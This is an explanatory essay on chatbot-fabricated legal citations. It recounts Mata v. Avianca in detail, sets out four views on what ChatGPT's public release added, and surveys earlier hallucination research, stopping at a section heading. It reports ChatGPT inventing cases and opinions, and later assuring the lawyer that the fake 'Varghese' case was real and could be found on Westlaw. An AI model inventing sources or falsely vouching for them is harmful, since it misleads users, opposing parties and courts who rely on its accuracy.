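# Invented legal citations: what public release of chatbots added to a known flaw

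## Mata v. Avianca: how invented cases reached a federal court

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, lets people use such a model through a chat window. Language models sometimes produce statements that read as fact but are false or have no source, which researchers call hallucinations. The best-known form in legal work is the fabricated citation, which refers to a court decision that does not exist or joins the name of one case to the reference of another. From 2023 on, judges penalized lawyers and people representing themselves for putting fabricated citations into court papers.

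AI laboratories knew before ChatGPT came out that language models invent things. People still disagree about what public release added to the problem, and about how much of the harm came from overreliance, meaning that users accepted the output without checking it as much as its error rate called for. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, a personal injury suit in federal court in New York, was the first case to make the problem widely known. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, wrote of "an unprecedented circumstance" in his *Order to Show Cause* (2023). Seven weeks later, his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) gave an almost day-by-day account of what the lawyers had done.

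### Citations and signatures

American courts decide cases largely by following earlier decisions. A lawyer who wants a judge to accept a point of law names a decision in which a court accepted it, and adds a citation so that the judge and the other side can read it. *How to Find a Case with the Citation* (Dingledy, 2024), a law library guide, uses the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954). The Supreme Court issued this decision in 1954, and it begins on page 483 of volume 347 of *United States Reports*. A series like this, which collects a court's decisions in order of date, is called a reporter. The *Federal Reporter* ("F.", "F.2d", "F.3d") covers the federal courts of appeals, and the *Federal Supplement* covers the federal trial courts. According to a guide from Vanderbilt University, the standard order is volume, reporter, page, and then the court and year in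 parentheses. So "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, for a 2019 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

A citation gives the volume, reporter and page of a decision, so anyone can check it quickly on Google Scholar or CourtListener, both of which are free. Judges cannot research every point in every case from scratch, so they rely on each side to cite real decisions and catch the other side's mistakes.

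They also rely on the signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every paper submitted to the court, and a person without a lawyer must sign personally. Whoever presents the paper certifies that, to the best of their belief "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. An argument can be wrong or unlikely to succeed without breaking the rule. Since 1993 the rule has also covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who learns after filing that an argument no longer has a basis may not keep making it. A court can punish a violation with a sanction, such as a fine or a reprimand. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers still often sign court papers without thinking about what the signature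 means.

### How a chatbot writes a citation to nothing

A program like ChatGPT works out which fragments of text should follow which, using a statistical model built on billions of examples (Weiser and Schweber, 2023, *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*). It picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Case citations are unusually regular text: a name, "v.", another name, a number, an abbreviation, a number, a court, a year. After "v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.," a number is likely, then "F.3d", and so on to the closing parenthesis. The correct numbers for *Brown v. Board of Education* appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually right. For an obscure question, the most likely continuation still looks like a citation, but the case may not exist. Unless someone connects the model to a database, it doesn't look up the cases it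 cites. Real and invented citations come from the same process and look the same on the page.

### A suit with a deadline problem

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee during an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He first sued in a New York state court in July 2020. Avianca's bankruptcy halted that suit, because American law automatically pauses ("stays") most lawsuits against a bankrupt company. When the bankruptcy ended, the two sides agreed to drop the first suit so that Mata could start again, according to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), the brief defending Mata's lawyer and his firm. Mata filed the second suit on February 2, 2022, and Avianca moved it to federal court later that month.

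Steven Schwartz, of the small firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had handled the case from the start, but he was not admitted to practice in that federal court. His colleague Peter LoDuca was, so LoDuca became the lawyer of record and signed the filings while Schwartz kept doing the legal work.

On January 13, 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because it was filed too late. A treaty, the Montreal Convention, governs injuries on international flights. Under Article 35(1), which the Ninth Circuit (2016) quoted in a dispute with another airline, passengers lose the right to damages unless they sue within two years of arrival. Mata filed his second suit about 29 months after his flight. His lawyers could reply that New York's own three-year limit applied, or that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the treaty's limit.

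Real precedent on the second point was against Mata's lawyers. In *Chen v. China Airlines Ltd* (2020), a judge in the neighboring Eastern District of New York had thrown out a passenger's late claim, quoting an earlier ruling that the treaty's time limit "is not subject to tolling". The same judge refused to make the losing side pay the airline's costs because he could not call the claims entirely meritless. Mata's lawyers could probably have made a weak argument honestly and lost without having to pay anything.

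### From "argue that" to "show me more cases"

Schwartz had practiced for about thirty years, by his own account always in state court, mostly on workers' compensation and personal injury cases. His firm paid for a research service called Fastcase and had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two large and more expensive legal databases. He was unable to search federal cases on Fastcase, which the firm later traced to a billing error, as Maulsby and colleagues explain. He turned instead to ChatGPT, which he knew about from his college-aged children and from articles about AI in law firms. He took the program for a highly sophisticated search engine that drew on public information, according to his declaration, much of which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

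He later gave the court his chat history, and Castel quoted the prompts. In the first, he told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. The reply was general and cited no cases. It described the treaty and the bankruptcy stay. According to the reply, the answer depended on the law of the country where the suit was filed, though courts have generally held the reverse, that the treaty exists to keep the limit uniform. The reply ended with the conclusion that a bankruptcy does toll the limit.

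Schwartz then asked the program to "provide case law in support", then to "show me specific holdings in federal cases", then to "show me more cases". Another prompt began "give me some cases". In the prompts the judge recounted, Schwartz never asked whether a bankruptcy pauses the treaty's time limit at all. Each time, he requested supporting material as though the answer were settled, and text that fits such a request looks like a supporting case. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

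The program supplied summaries of the made-up cases, along with long, very favorable quotations. Each time Schwartz asked for the decisions themselves, it returned what it labeled a "brief excerpt", with a caption, legal analysis and further citations. He assumed at the time that the program was picking out the passages relevant to his search, but later conceded that the missing full texts should have made him more skeptical.

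### The filing, the reply and the copies

LoDuca filed the opposition to Avianca's motion on March 1, 2023, with a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style ("I was basically looking for a flow," he testified) and had not opened any of the decisions it cited. Schwartz had written it entirely from ChatGPT's excerpts, without the full text of any of the invented cases. The filing also cited real decisions, but by Castel's count only one fully supported the point it was cited for, and another did so in part. The rest were misrepresented authority, meaning real decisions cited for something they do not hold.

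Two weeks later, on March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court in a five-page reply that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they found did not support what Mata's side claimed. They listed seven by name and citation, putting each name in quotation marks to distinguish nonexistent cases from real ones that did not support the argument. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but still did not believe that a computer program could invent a case. He recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Neither man withdrew the filing that cited the cases.

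The judge then searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On April 11 he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of eight decisions or lose the suit, and on April 12 he added a ninth. Schwartz understood from these orders that the court had searched for the cases and not found them. LoDuca asked for a week's extension, falsely saying that he was away on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away.

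Schwartz could print two of the nine decisions from Fastcase. He went back to ChatGPT for six others, and it again produced partial texts. He reported the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, as impossible to locate, although the chatbot had produced an excerpt from it during his earlier research. He later said it had not occurred to him to walk to a bar association library that had Westlaw. He drafted an affidavit for LoDuca to swear and took it to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away, and LoDuca looked it over and signed it. The affidavit, filed on April 25, had the six invented opinions attached and included a caution that they might contain "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database.

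### Inside the "Varghese" opinion

The lead opinion in Mata's argument was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". At a glance it looks real, with a caption, a docket number in the right format and a panel of three real appeals judges. Adalberto Jordan, its supposed author, and Robin Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Patrick Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth. His presence alone would not show that the opinion was fake, because appeals judges sometimes sit as guests on another circuit. Maulsby and colleagues pointed out that an asterisk beside his name could suggest such a visit.

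Castel asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, who replied that no party named Varghese had appeared there since its electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number given for "Varghese", 18-13694, belonged to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The cited page, 1339 of volume 925, falls in the middle of a decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The chatbot's answer, as the defense lawyers quoted it, dated "Varghese" to 2009, but the filing gave the year as 2019.

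The text of the opinion is also incoherent, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the trial court, but a few paragraphs later he is in a different kind. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China, and the opinion stops without a conclusion.

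"Varghese" also rests on precedents of its own, and he looked those up as well. Six of them do not exist as cited:

| Citation inside "Varghese" | Case actually at that reference |
|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) |
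| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders in other cases |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean Offshore Deepwater Drilling*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (11th Cir. 2014) |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

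The errors follow a pattern consistent with a program that reproduces the regularities of legal text. The years are mostly right for the volumes, and in three rows both the court and the year match the case actually found at that citation. Two of the names belong to real decisions: *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a Supreme Court case at 516 U.S. 217, and *In re BDC 56 LLC*, at 330 F.3d 111. The false citations for both have the right volume number but the wrong reporter.

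"Varghese" also cites other real cases by their correct names and numbers, but with quotations they do not contain or for points they do not address. One of these, *In re Rimstat*, is a decision about punishing lawyers under Rule 11. These errors are harder to catch because a reader who checks only whether the case exists will find that it does.

The other invented opinions were also flawed. "Miller v. United Airlines" applies a treaty on international flights to the crash of a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs, and refers to a 1992 United bankruptcy of which there is no public record. "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent. Fake cases spread easily once they are on file. The lawyers who defended Schwartz accidentally listed three of them among the authorities in the first version of their own brief,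 but caught and corrected the mistake.

### The admission and the hearing

On May 4 the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz made the first admission in his *Affidavit* (2023), filed on May 25. He took responsibility for the research, said that he had consulted ChatGPT "to supplement the legal research performed", and swore that he had been unaware its content could be false. He attached phone screenshots in which he had asked the chatbot whether "Varghese" was real. It replied that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

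Those screenshots became the best-remembered detail of the case, but the dates do not support reading them as proof that ChatGPT's answers had overcome a careful man's doubts. In May, Schwartz offered them as evidence that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggests that he asked before filing. In his June 6 declaration, he said he had asked only after the May 4 order, when he already strongly suspected that the case he was asking about was fake. Maulsby and colleagues used both versions in a single brief. If the June account is right, the reassurance came after all the filings, so it caused none of them.

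Asked at the June 8 hearing what other research ChatGPT had supplemented, Schwartz agreed that there had been almost none and that the chatbot "became my last resort". More importantly, he admitted that he had known of free websites where he could enter a citation, and that he had looked for "Varghese" and not found it. Castel could not determine whether this search came before the March filing or only before the April affidavit, but either way Schwartz then submitted the case to the court without disclosing the failed search. Castel also did not believe some of his testimony, including the claim that he had taken "F.3d" to mean "federal district, third department".

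Schwartz's lawyers, Maulsby and colleagues, had a reasonable defense of his conduct in February 2023. ChatGPT was new, the press coverage was glowing, and the notice on its home page warned only that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". They argued that the same could be said of almost any web search, and that nobody would read the notice as a warning that ChatGPT might invent whole cases. This is a persuasive account of why a lawyer might have been fooled in February. It is much less persuasive for April, because by then the opposing lawyers had said that the cases could not be found, and Schwartz knew the judge had looked for them without success.

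### What the judge punished

The order of June 22 depended on that difference. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the accused lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough for a penalty. When a judge acts on his own initiative, the lawyer gets no such grace period, so the appeals court over New York requires the judge to find bad faith. Carelessness isn't enough, but a lawyer who sees a high probability that something is false and deliberately avoids confirming it does act in bad faith, because the law treats such avoidance as knowledge.

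Castel assessed the two men separately. He found that Schwartz acted in bad faith because his April affidavit omitted his failed search for "Varghese" and because he gave misleading accounts afterward. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" alone would have been merely unreasonable. He found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing the first filing on March 1 without checking it at all, though an inadequate check might have been an honest failing. He added that LoDuca had sworn to the April affidavit without any basis for knowing whether it was true, and had told the court a false story about a vacation. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or his April orders.

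The judge noted that lawyers have always had help from juniors, students and databases, and he saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance", though that wording covers only reliable tools. He objected that two lawyers had stopped making sure their filings were accurate, and he opened the order with a list of the harms this causes, from the opponent's wasted money to cynicism about the courts. He also considered the federal crime of forging a judge's signature, but set it aside because the fake opinions bore no signature or seal.

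LoDuca, Schwartz and the firm jointly owed a penalty of $5,000. The money went to the court rather than to Avianca, whose lawyers had not asked for their fees. The sum was small because a Rule 11 sanction must be limited to what deterrence requires, and Castel thought little more was necessary given the severe publicity, the sincere remorse, the two men's clean disciplinary records and the AI training the firm had already arranged for its lawyers. Judges in later cases imposed much more. Castel also made the respondents write to Mata and to each of the six judges falsely named as having written the opinions, enclosing the order and the fake opinion in question. He did not require an apology because he thought a forced one would not be sincere.

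The firm said it would comply but disputed the finding. It called the episode a good-faith mistake by lawyers who had not imagined that software could invent cases, according to the ABA Journal article *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

### How the injury suit ended

The judge had threatened in April to dismiss Mata's suit if LoDuca failed to produce the decisions, but he eventually dismissed it because Mata had filed too late under the treaty. According to the case summary in Lexplug's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the judge ruled that the two-year limit is a condition of having a claim at all, so nothing pauses it, not even a bankruptcy stay. He relied on *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*, a real 1998 decision by the federal appeals court for New York about an earlier treaty with the same wording. Mata's time had therefore run out on August 28, 2021, five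 months before he filed the second suit. He had filed his first suit in time, in July 2020, but he and Avianca had agreed to drop it.

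## Four views of what public release added

People who agree on what happened in *Mata* still disagree about how much of it to attribute to the public release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's general position is that developers learn things from release that they can't learn in a laboratory. Critics reply that the flaw was already known, and that release mostly shifted the harm onto other people. Many judges see the problem as lawyers failing to read what they cite, a fault older than AI. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar who keeps the main database of these cases, thinks the harm is real but small, and that better tools are already reducing it.

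### Learning from release

Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models in steps, watches what people do with them, and uses what it learns on the next one. Miles Brundage and seven colleagues made the case for this policy in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), about nine months before ChatGPT came out. By then outside developers had been using GPT-3, an earlier model, for almost two years, and some of the abuse had surprised the company. Its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, because research had pointed to that risk, but they also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people role-playing racist fantasies. They had capped the length of the model's output because they feared long fake articles, then found in a pilot that the cap did little to stop people breaking the rules. Brundage and his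 colleagues concluded that deployment had improved their understanding of safety "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published five weeks after Mata's lawyers filed their invented cases. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," it wrote. It also argued for releasing models gradually because society needs time to adjust as AI improves, and because users' corrections make the models better. ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for GPT-4, which OpenAI rated 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The company conceded that it still had much to do to reduce hallucinations and to teach the public about them.

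OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for people in the field, because their judgments of it depended on how they expected AI to progress. Those who expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump want great caution with today's systems, as practice for the jump, while those who expect steady progress want to learn from each system before the next one comes. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump and now expects steady progress. The company still defends learning from systems in use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures the company's tests had missed, and argued that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

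None of these statements deals with court filings, but the argument applies to them fairly well. A laboratory can ask a model for a thousand citations and count the fakes, but it would find it much harder to foresee that an experienced lawyer like Steven Schwartz would mistake ChatGPT for a search engine. The harm in *Mata* resulted from both the flaw and his mistake, and testing the model alone would have revealed only the flaw.

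The point about timing is also somewhat convincing, because people were going to use these programs for serious work eventually. By OpenAI's reasoning, it was better for the courts to learn about invented cases in 2023, from a weak claim about an injured knee, than years later, when far more people depended on the programs.

### A known flaw and other people's costs

The case for learning from public release depends on how much there was to learn. People who wanted bad text had surprised Brundage and his colleagues, but Schwartz wanted real cases. Researchers had warned for years that language models make things up, and the 2022 post mentioned OpenAI's work on having a model look up information to answer "more truthfully". Legal questions are easy to foresee once a company offers the public a program that answers questions.

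In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, gave the fullest account of who is harmed. Lawyers are humiliated and sanctioned, but their clients suffer too, and some of them face prosecution or the loss of their parental rights. Opposing lawyers waste time looking for nonexistent cases, and busy courts have to police the problem while keeping the fakes out of their own opinions. She was angriest about the harm to people without lawyers, who made up most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Most people cannot afford a lawyer, so they turn to free or cheap chatbots, and she called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them". She criticized the companies for overselling their tools and hiding the defects, writing that "their marketing shouldn't outgun their disclaimers", but she did not argue that OpenAI should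 have kept ChatGPT in the laboratory.

Law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) found in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that the companies' terms restrict users' access to the courts, remove long-established grounds for suing, and sharply limit the money a user can recover. They want lawmakers to void some of these terms. Their finding supports the charge that the companies have shifted the burden to others, but it concerns users who signed up, not third parties such as Avianca and Judge Castel, who never agreed to any terms with OpenAI.

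Other critics doubt that the public learned much in return. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked how often chatbot users sought legal advice and how often they got wrong answers. They wrote that nobody outside the companies knew, and that the debate was going on "in a data vacuum". OpenAI had written in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law* about two years after *Mata*. It described invented cases as "a routine occurrence" that still seemed to shock the lawyers involved.

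When *Mata* made the news, the programmer Simon Willison thought the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, looking at Charlotin's growing list, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

Three more objections apply to iterative deployment in particular. One is that the step was too large. The practices that Brundage and his colleagues recommended in 2022 included private trials with few users, reviews of what each customer planned to do, and limits on volume. They added in a footnote that some models benefit more than others from study before release. OpenAI released ChatGPT straight to the general public. A trial with a few dozen law offices might have turned up invented citations within a week, with almost no harm to any court. Brundage, who has since left OpenAI, has also disputed the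 company's account of its past. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the decision to hold back GPT-2, an earlier model, to the old belief in a sudden jump. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting history.

A defender of the release can reasonably reply that lawyers in a small trial of a chatbot know they are testing it and have been told what to watch for. Schwartz made his mistake without any such briefing, so a small trial would have revealed the fake cases but not how readily an experienced lawyer would file them.

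The objection about feedback seems harder to answer. OpenAI improved GPT-4 with answers that users had flagged as incorrect, but users can flag only the errors they notice, and the invented cases that reach a judge are the ones the user missed. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers caught them and properly told the court rather than OpenAI. A company could still learn from court decisions, which are public, but the burden of producing that record would have fallen on judges and the people harmed by the invented citations.

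Public release also raises the issue of consent. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone AI affects should have "a significant say" in how it develops. An opposing party who pays a lawyer to chase fake cases had no say in whether to be part of how people learned about the flaw. Defenders can answer that the same is true of most new technology, including cars, and that people who never agreed also receive the benefits.

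### The duty to read what one cites

Many judges think the software hardly matters. In January 2024 the federal appeals court for New York considered a brief by the lawyer Jae Lee, who had cited a case that ChatGPT invented. She suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Rebukes Atty For Fake Citation In Latest AI Blunder*. The judges acknowledged that other courts had adopted AI rules but wrote, in a passage The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, that "such a rule is not necessary to inform a licensed attorney" that her filings must be accurate.

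Other appeals courts have taken the same view. When the Fifth Circuit rejected a special rule on AI in briefs in 2024, it warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". The Sixth Circuit wrote in 2026 that lawyers' duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the chatbot to a junior lawyer whose work the senior partner must always review. Calvert (2026) made the point in *A Ceaseless Struggle* for at least the fourth time in three years, and he admitted that some lawyers had not learned from their colleagues' mistakes.

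This view is strongest when applied to *Mata* itself. A lawyer who cites a decision without reading it takes a risk, whether the citation came from ChatGPT, a tired junior or an old brief in the office files. Looking up the citation protects the court against errors from any of these sources. Castel punished the lawyers for their own conduct, and no improvement in ChatGPT would have made it acceptable to sign an unchecked brief or mislead the court.

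Some who hold this view conclude that courts need no new rules. Grossman, Grimm (a retired federal judge) and Brown made this case in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), written within months of *Mata*, when individual judges had begun ordering lawyers to disclose their use of AI. They argued that citing a nonexistent case is already a false statement to the court, and "it does not matter if GenAI told you so". If the penalties under Rule 11 do not deter a lawyer, a certification requirement is unlikely to. They also thought the orders did some harm, because it was unclear whether a grammar checker counted as AI, and nervous lawyers might give up tools that could make legal help cheaper.

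Alexander Paykin's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (2026) made a similar case against a New York bill that would require a sworn disclosure with every filing AI helped to draft. Paykin pointed out that the bill defines generative AI so broadly that it covers spell-checkers, scanning software and the calendar on a lawyer's phone. New York already has several ways to punish a lawyer who files fake cases, including a law against deceiving courts that he traces to an English statute of 1275.

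Others accept the duty but want it stated explicitly. *Mandatory AI Disclosures*, a Vermont Law Review piece, argues for a single federal disclosure rule to replace the current patchwork. California's bar proposed amending its ethics rules to expressly require lawyers to verify citations. In *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, Pfefferkorn (2026) called the proposal a good start and asked for more, including rules on faked evidence.

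This view applies poorly to people who represent themselves. Rule 11 binds them too, but they have no professional training. In 2023, Grossman, Grimm and Brown expected such people, who might never have access to lawyers' databases, to rely on free chatbots instead. They proposed that courts post warnings on their websites. They opposed requiring lawyers to disclose AI help but had no objection to requiring it of people without lawyers.

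### A small harm and a technical fault

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he was teaching a class on the limits of language models and found little data on hallucinations. He wanted to know whether they "were actually an issue". By November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He regards hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue" that developers can fix to some extent. His quarterly count had been falling through the year, which he credited mostly to better models and tools.

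He held much the same view while the count was still rising. In December 2025, with five or six new cases a day and the work wearing him out, he told Bloomberg Government that the cases were an acceptable downside of AI (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). He believed that AI was good for the profession and helped people get access to justice, and he attributed the trouble to AI being "not a mature technology". He still found the tools worth using himself, though he had to work around their hallucinations. Pfefferkorn, interviewed for the same article, said the problem was "metastasizing".

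The best argument on Charlotin's side is that documented cases of invented citations are a tiny share of all US cases. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, puts the documented rate at about one in 41,000 US cases since the start of 2023. Clio adds that the true figure is almost certainly higher, because some bad citations go unnoticed. Charlotin agrees, and told MPR News (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". But a full account of what release did to the courts would also have to count the good results, which his database leaves out, such as a tenant who used a chatbot to write a sound answer to an eviction claim, or a lawyer who saved a client ten hours of fees.

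People already disagreed in 2023 about whether developers could fix the flaw. Fortune (2023) quoted an executive named Orlick, whose startup sold access to several companies' models. He knew that hallucinations would be hard to fix and doubted that the models would ever be perfect, but he expected them to keep improving. Charlotin's "to some extent" is about as cautious. He has also compared legal software vendors' past and present advertising. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), he found that most of the main vendors had made exaggerated claims about hallucinations and later backed away from them.

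### Where the views fit together

A lawyer can be fully responsible to the court for what she signs, and the company can still be responsible to the public for how it sold the tool. Pfefferkorn takes both positions in one essay, writing that "the buck stops with the attorney" but that the companies must stop overselling their tools. Grossman, Grimm and Brown thought existing rules were enough for lawyers, but also wrote that technology companies "have been rushing GenAI products to market". Rule 11 applies only to the people who present a paper to the court and those responsible for them, so a sanction under it does not settle whether the toolmaker is also to blame.

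Charlotin's view is compatible with OpenAI's, because if the fault is technical and users' corrections helped to fix it, release sped up the fix. It is also compatible with the complaint about marketing, as his own work on vendors shows. OpenAI and its critics do disagree about whether the company learned enough from the public to justify the harm to the public. Both could be partly right, because OpenAI may have learned a great deal about its users in general but very little about invented cases.

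### The questions that divide them

Warnings before November 2022 that models invent sources, or that people would trust them on legal questions, would favor the critics, because OpenAI could then have foreseen the problem. If the warnings covered only false statements in general, and nobody expected trained professionals to file a model's output without reading it, OpenAI would have a better claim to have learned something by releasing the model.

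Charlotin's view depends most on the error rates. It holds only if they are low or falling in the tools people actually use, including the free ones. High rates in products that lawyers buy as reliable would support the critics' view. The Fifth Circuit observed in 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot, so a drop in wholly invented cases might hide a rise in these. The judges' view depends less on the rate, since a lawyer has to check the citations in any event.

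Which view is right depends partly on why people did not check the citations. If most of them knew the risk and were lazy or in a hurry, that would support the judges and the common belief that the harm came mainly from overreliance. If they believed the advertising or had no practical way to look up a case, the critics would have the better explanation. The reasons may well differ between lawyers and people representing themselves, and between 2023 and 2026.

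The number of cases is disputed because nobody knows how many go undetected. Charlotin's view would be stronger if invented citations appeared in only a small share of all filings, and that share were shrinking as more people use AI. His view would be weaker if judges and opponents miss most of the fakes, or if judges have stopped bothering to write about them. Either finding would support Marcus, who thinks the known cases are "probably a tiny fraction" of the total.

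The judges' view looks best if whoever signed the filing bears the cost and the winning side gets its money back. It looks worse if clients lose good claims because of their lawyers' mistakes, or if opponents and courts bear most of the expense. Heavy losses among people without lawyers would be the strongest evidence for Pfefferkorn's view, while small costs for everyone would favor Charlotin's.

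Two of these views also depend on whether anyone changed what they did. OpenAI's argument requires that companies changed their models, or what they told users, because of something they learned from release. If the models improved through research the companies would have done anyway, Charlotin could still be right about the fault and OpenAI wrong about the value of release. On the judges' view, hearing about sanctions should make lawyers check their citations. If lawyers kept citing fake cases after years of penalties and headlines, they would still have a duty to check, but courts could not rely on that duty alone to stop the problem.

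## What laboratories knew before ChatGPT was released

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen a case like *Mata* depends on whether that required knowing that language models invent things, that they invent sources in particular, or that people would take those sources into court. By November 2022 researchers had shown many times that models invent things. There was less evidence that they invent sources, and the most public part of it came out two weeks before ChatGPT. On courts, researchers had predicted harm from bad legal advice but had not measured any.

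### False summaries and popular myths

Programs that summarize articles are convenient for studying hallucination because a tester can compare the summary with the original. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google Research (2020) had four programs summarize 500 randomly chosen BBC articles in one sentence each. They added the introductory sentence a BBC journalist had written for each article, for a total of 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators read every summary beside its article and marked any words the article did not support.

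Between 73% and 79% of the programs' summaries contained unsupported material, counting only words that all three annotators marked. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A program's summary described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and reported that he had won the election itself.

Those percentages count unsupported words, which are not always wrong. The annotators also found them in 77% of the journalists' sentences. A journalist often knows something the article leaves out, such as a politician's title, and programs trained on such sentences learn to add background too. Maynez and colleagues therefore had annotators check the programs' additions from outside the article against Wikipedia and Google. More than 90% were wrong.

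The usual automatic score for summaries counted the words a summary shared with a human-written one, and it barely tracked whether the summary was true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a review of the field, repeats this warning and cites an earlier study in which 25% of summaries from three leading programs had invented content. The gap between 25% and more than 70% shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the texts and on what the testers count, but either figure was too high for anyone in the field to have thought the problem rare.

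A summarizing program works from a supplied article, whereas ChatGPT in 2022 answered from what it had retained in training. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models under that condition, using 817 questions in 38 categories, including law, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthful answers, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. When asked which relative a person may not marry in California, GPT-3 wrongly answered a first cousin.

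The larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues thought the larger models were probably better at reproducing what people write, including myths.

The 58% is a poor guide to how GPT-3 handled ordinary questions, since the three researchers had written theirs to trip it up and, for about half the set, had thrown out those it reliably got right. They were also testing for popular myths, and repeating a myth is a different fault from inventing a court case. The paper still matters here because Hilton worked at OpenAI. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he had helped write that deployed models make false statements to users and that legal advice demands high accuracy. Lin and colleagues worried that people might hold back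 from using models in such fields until they had clear evidence of reliability, but Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research without that evidence.

### Bad legal advice on DeepMind's list

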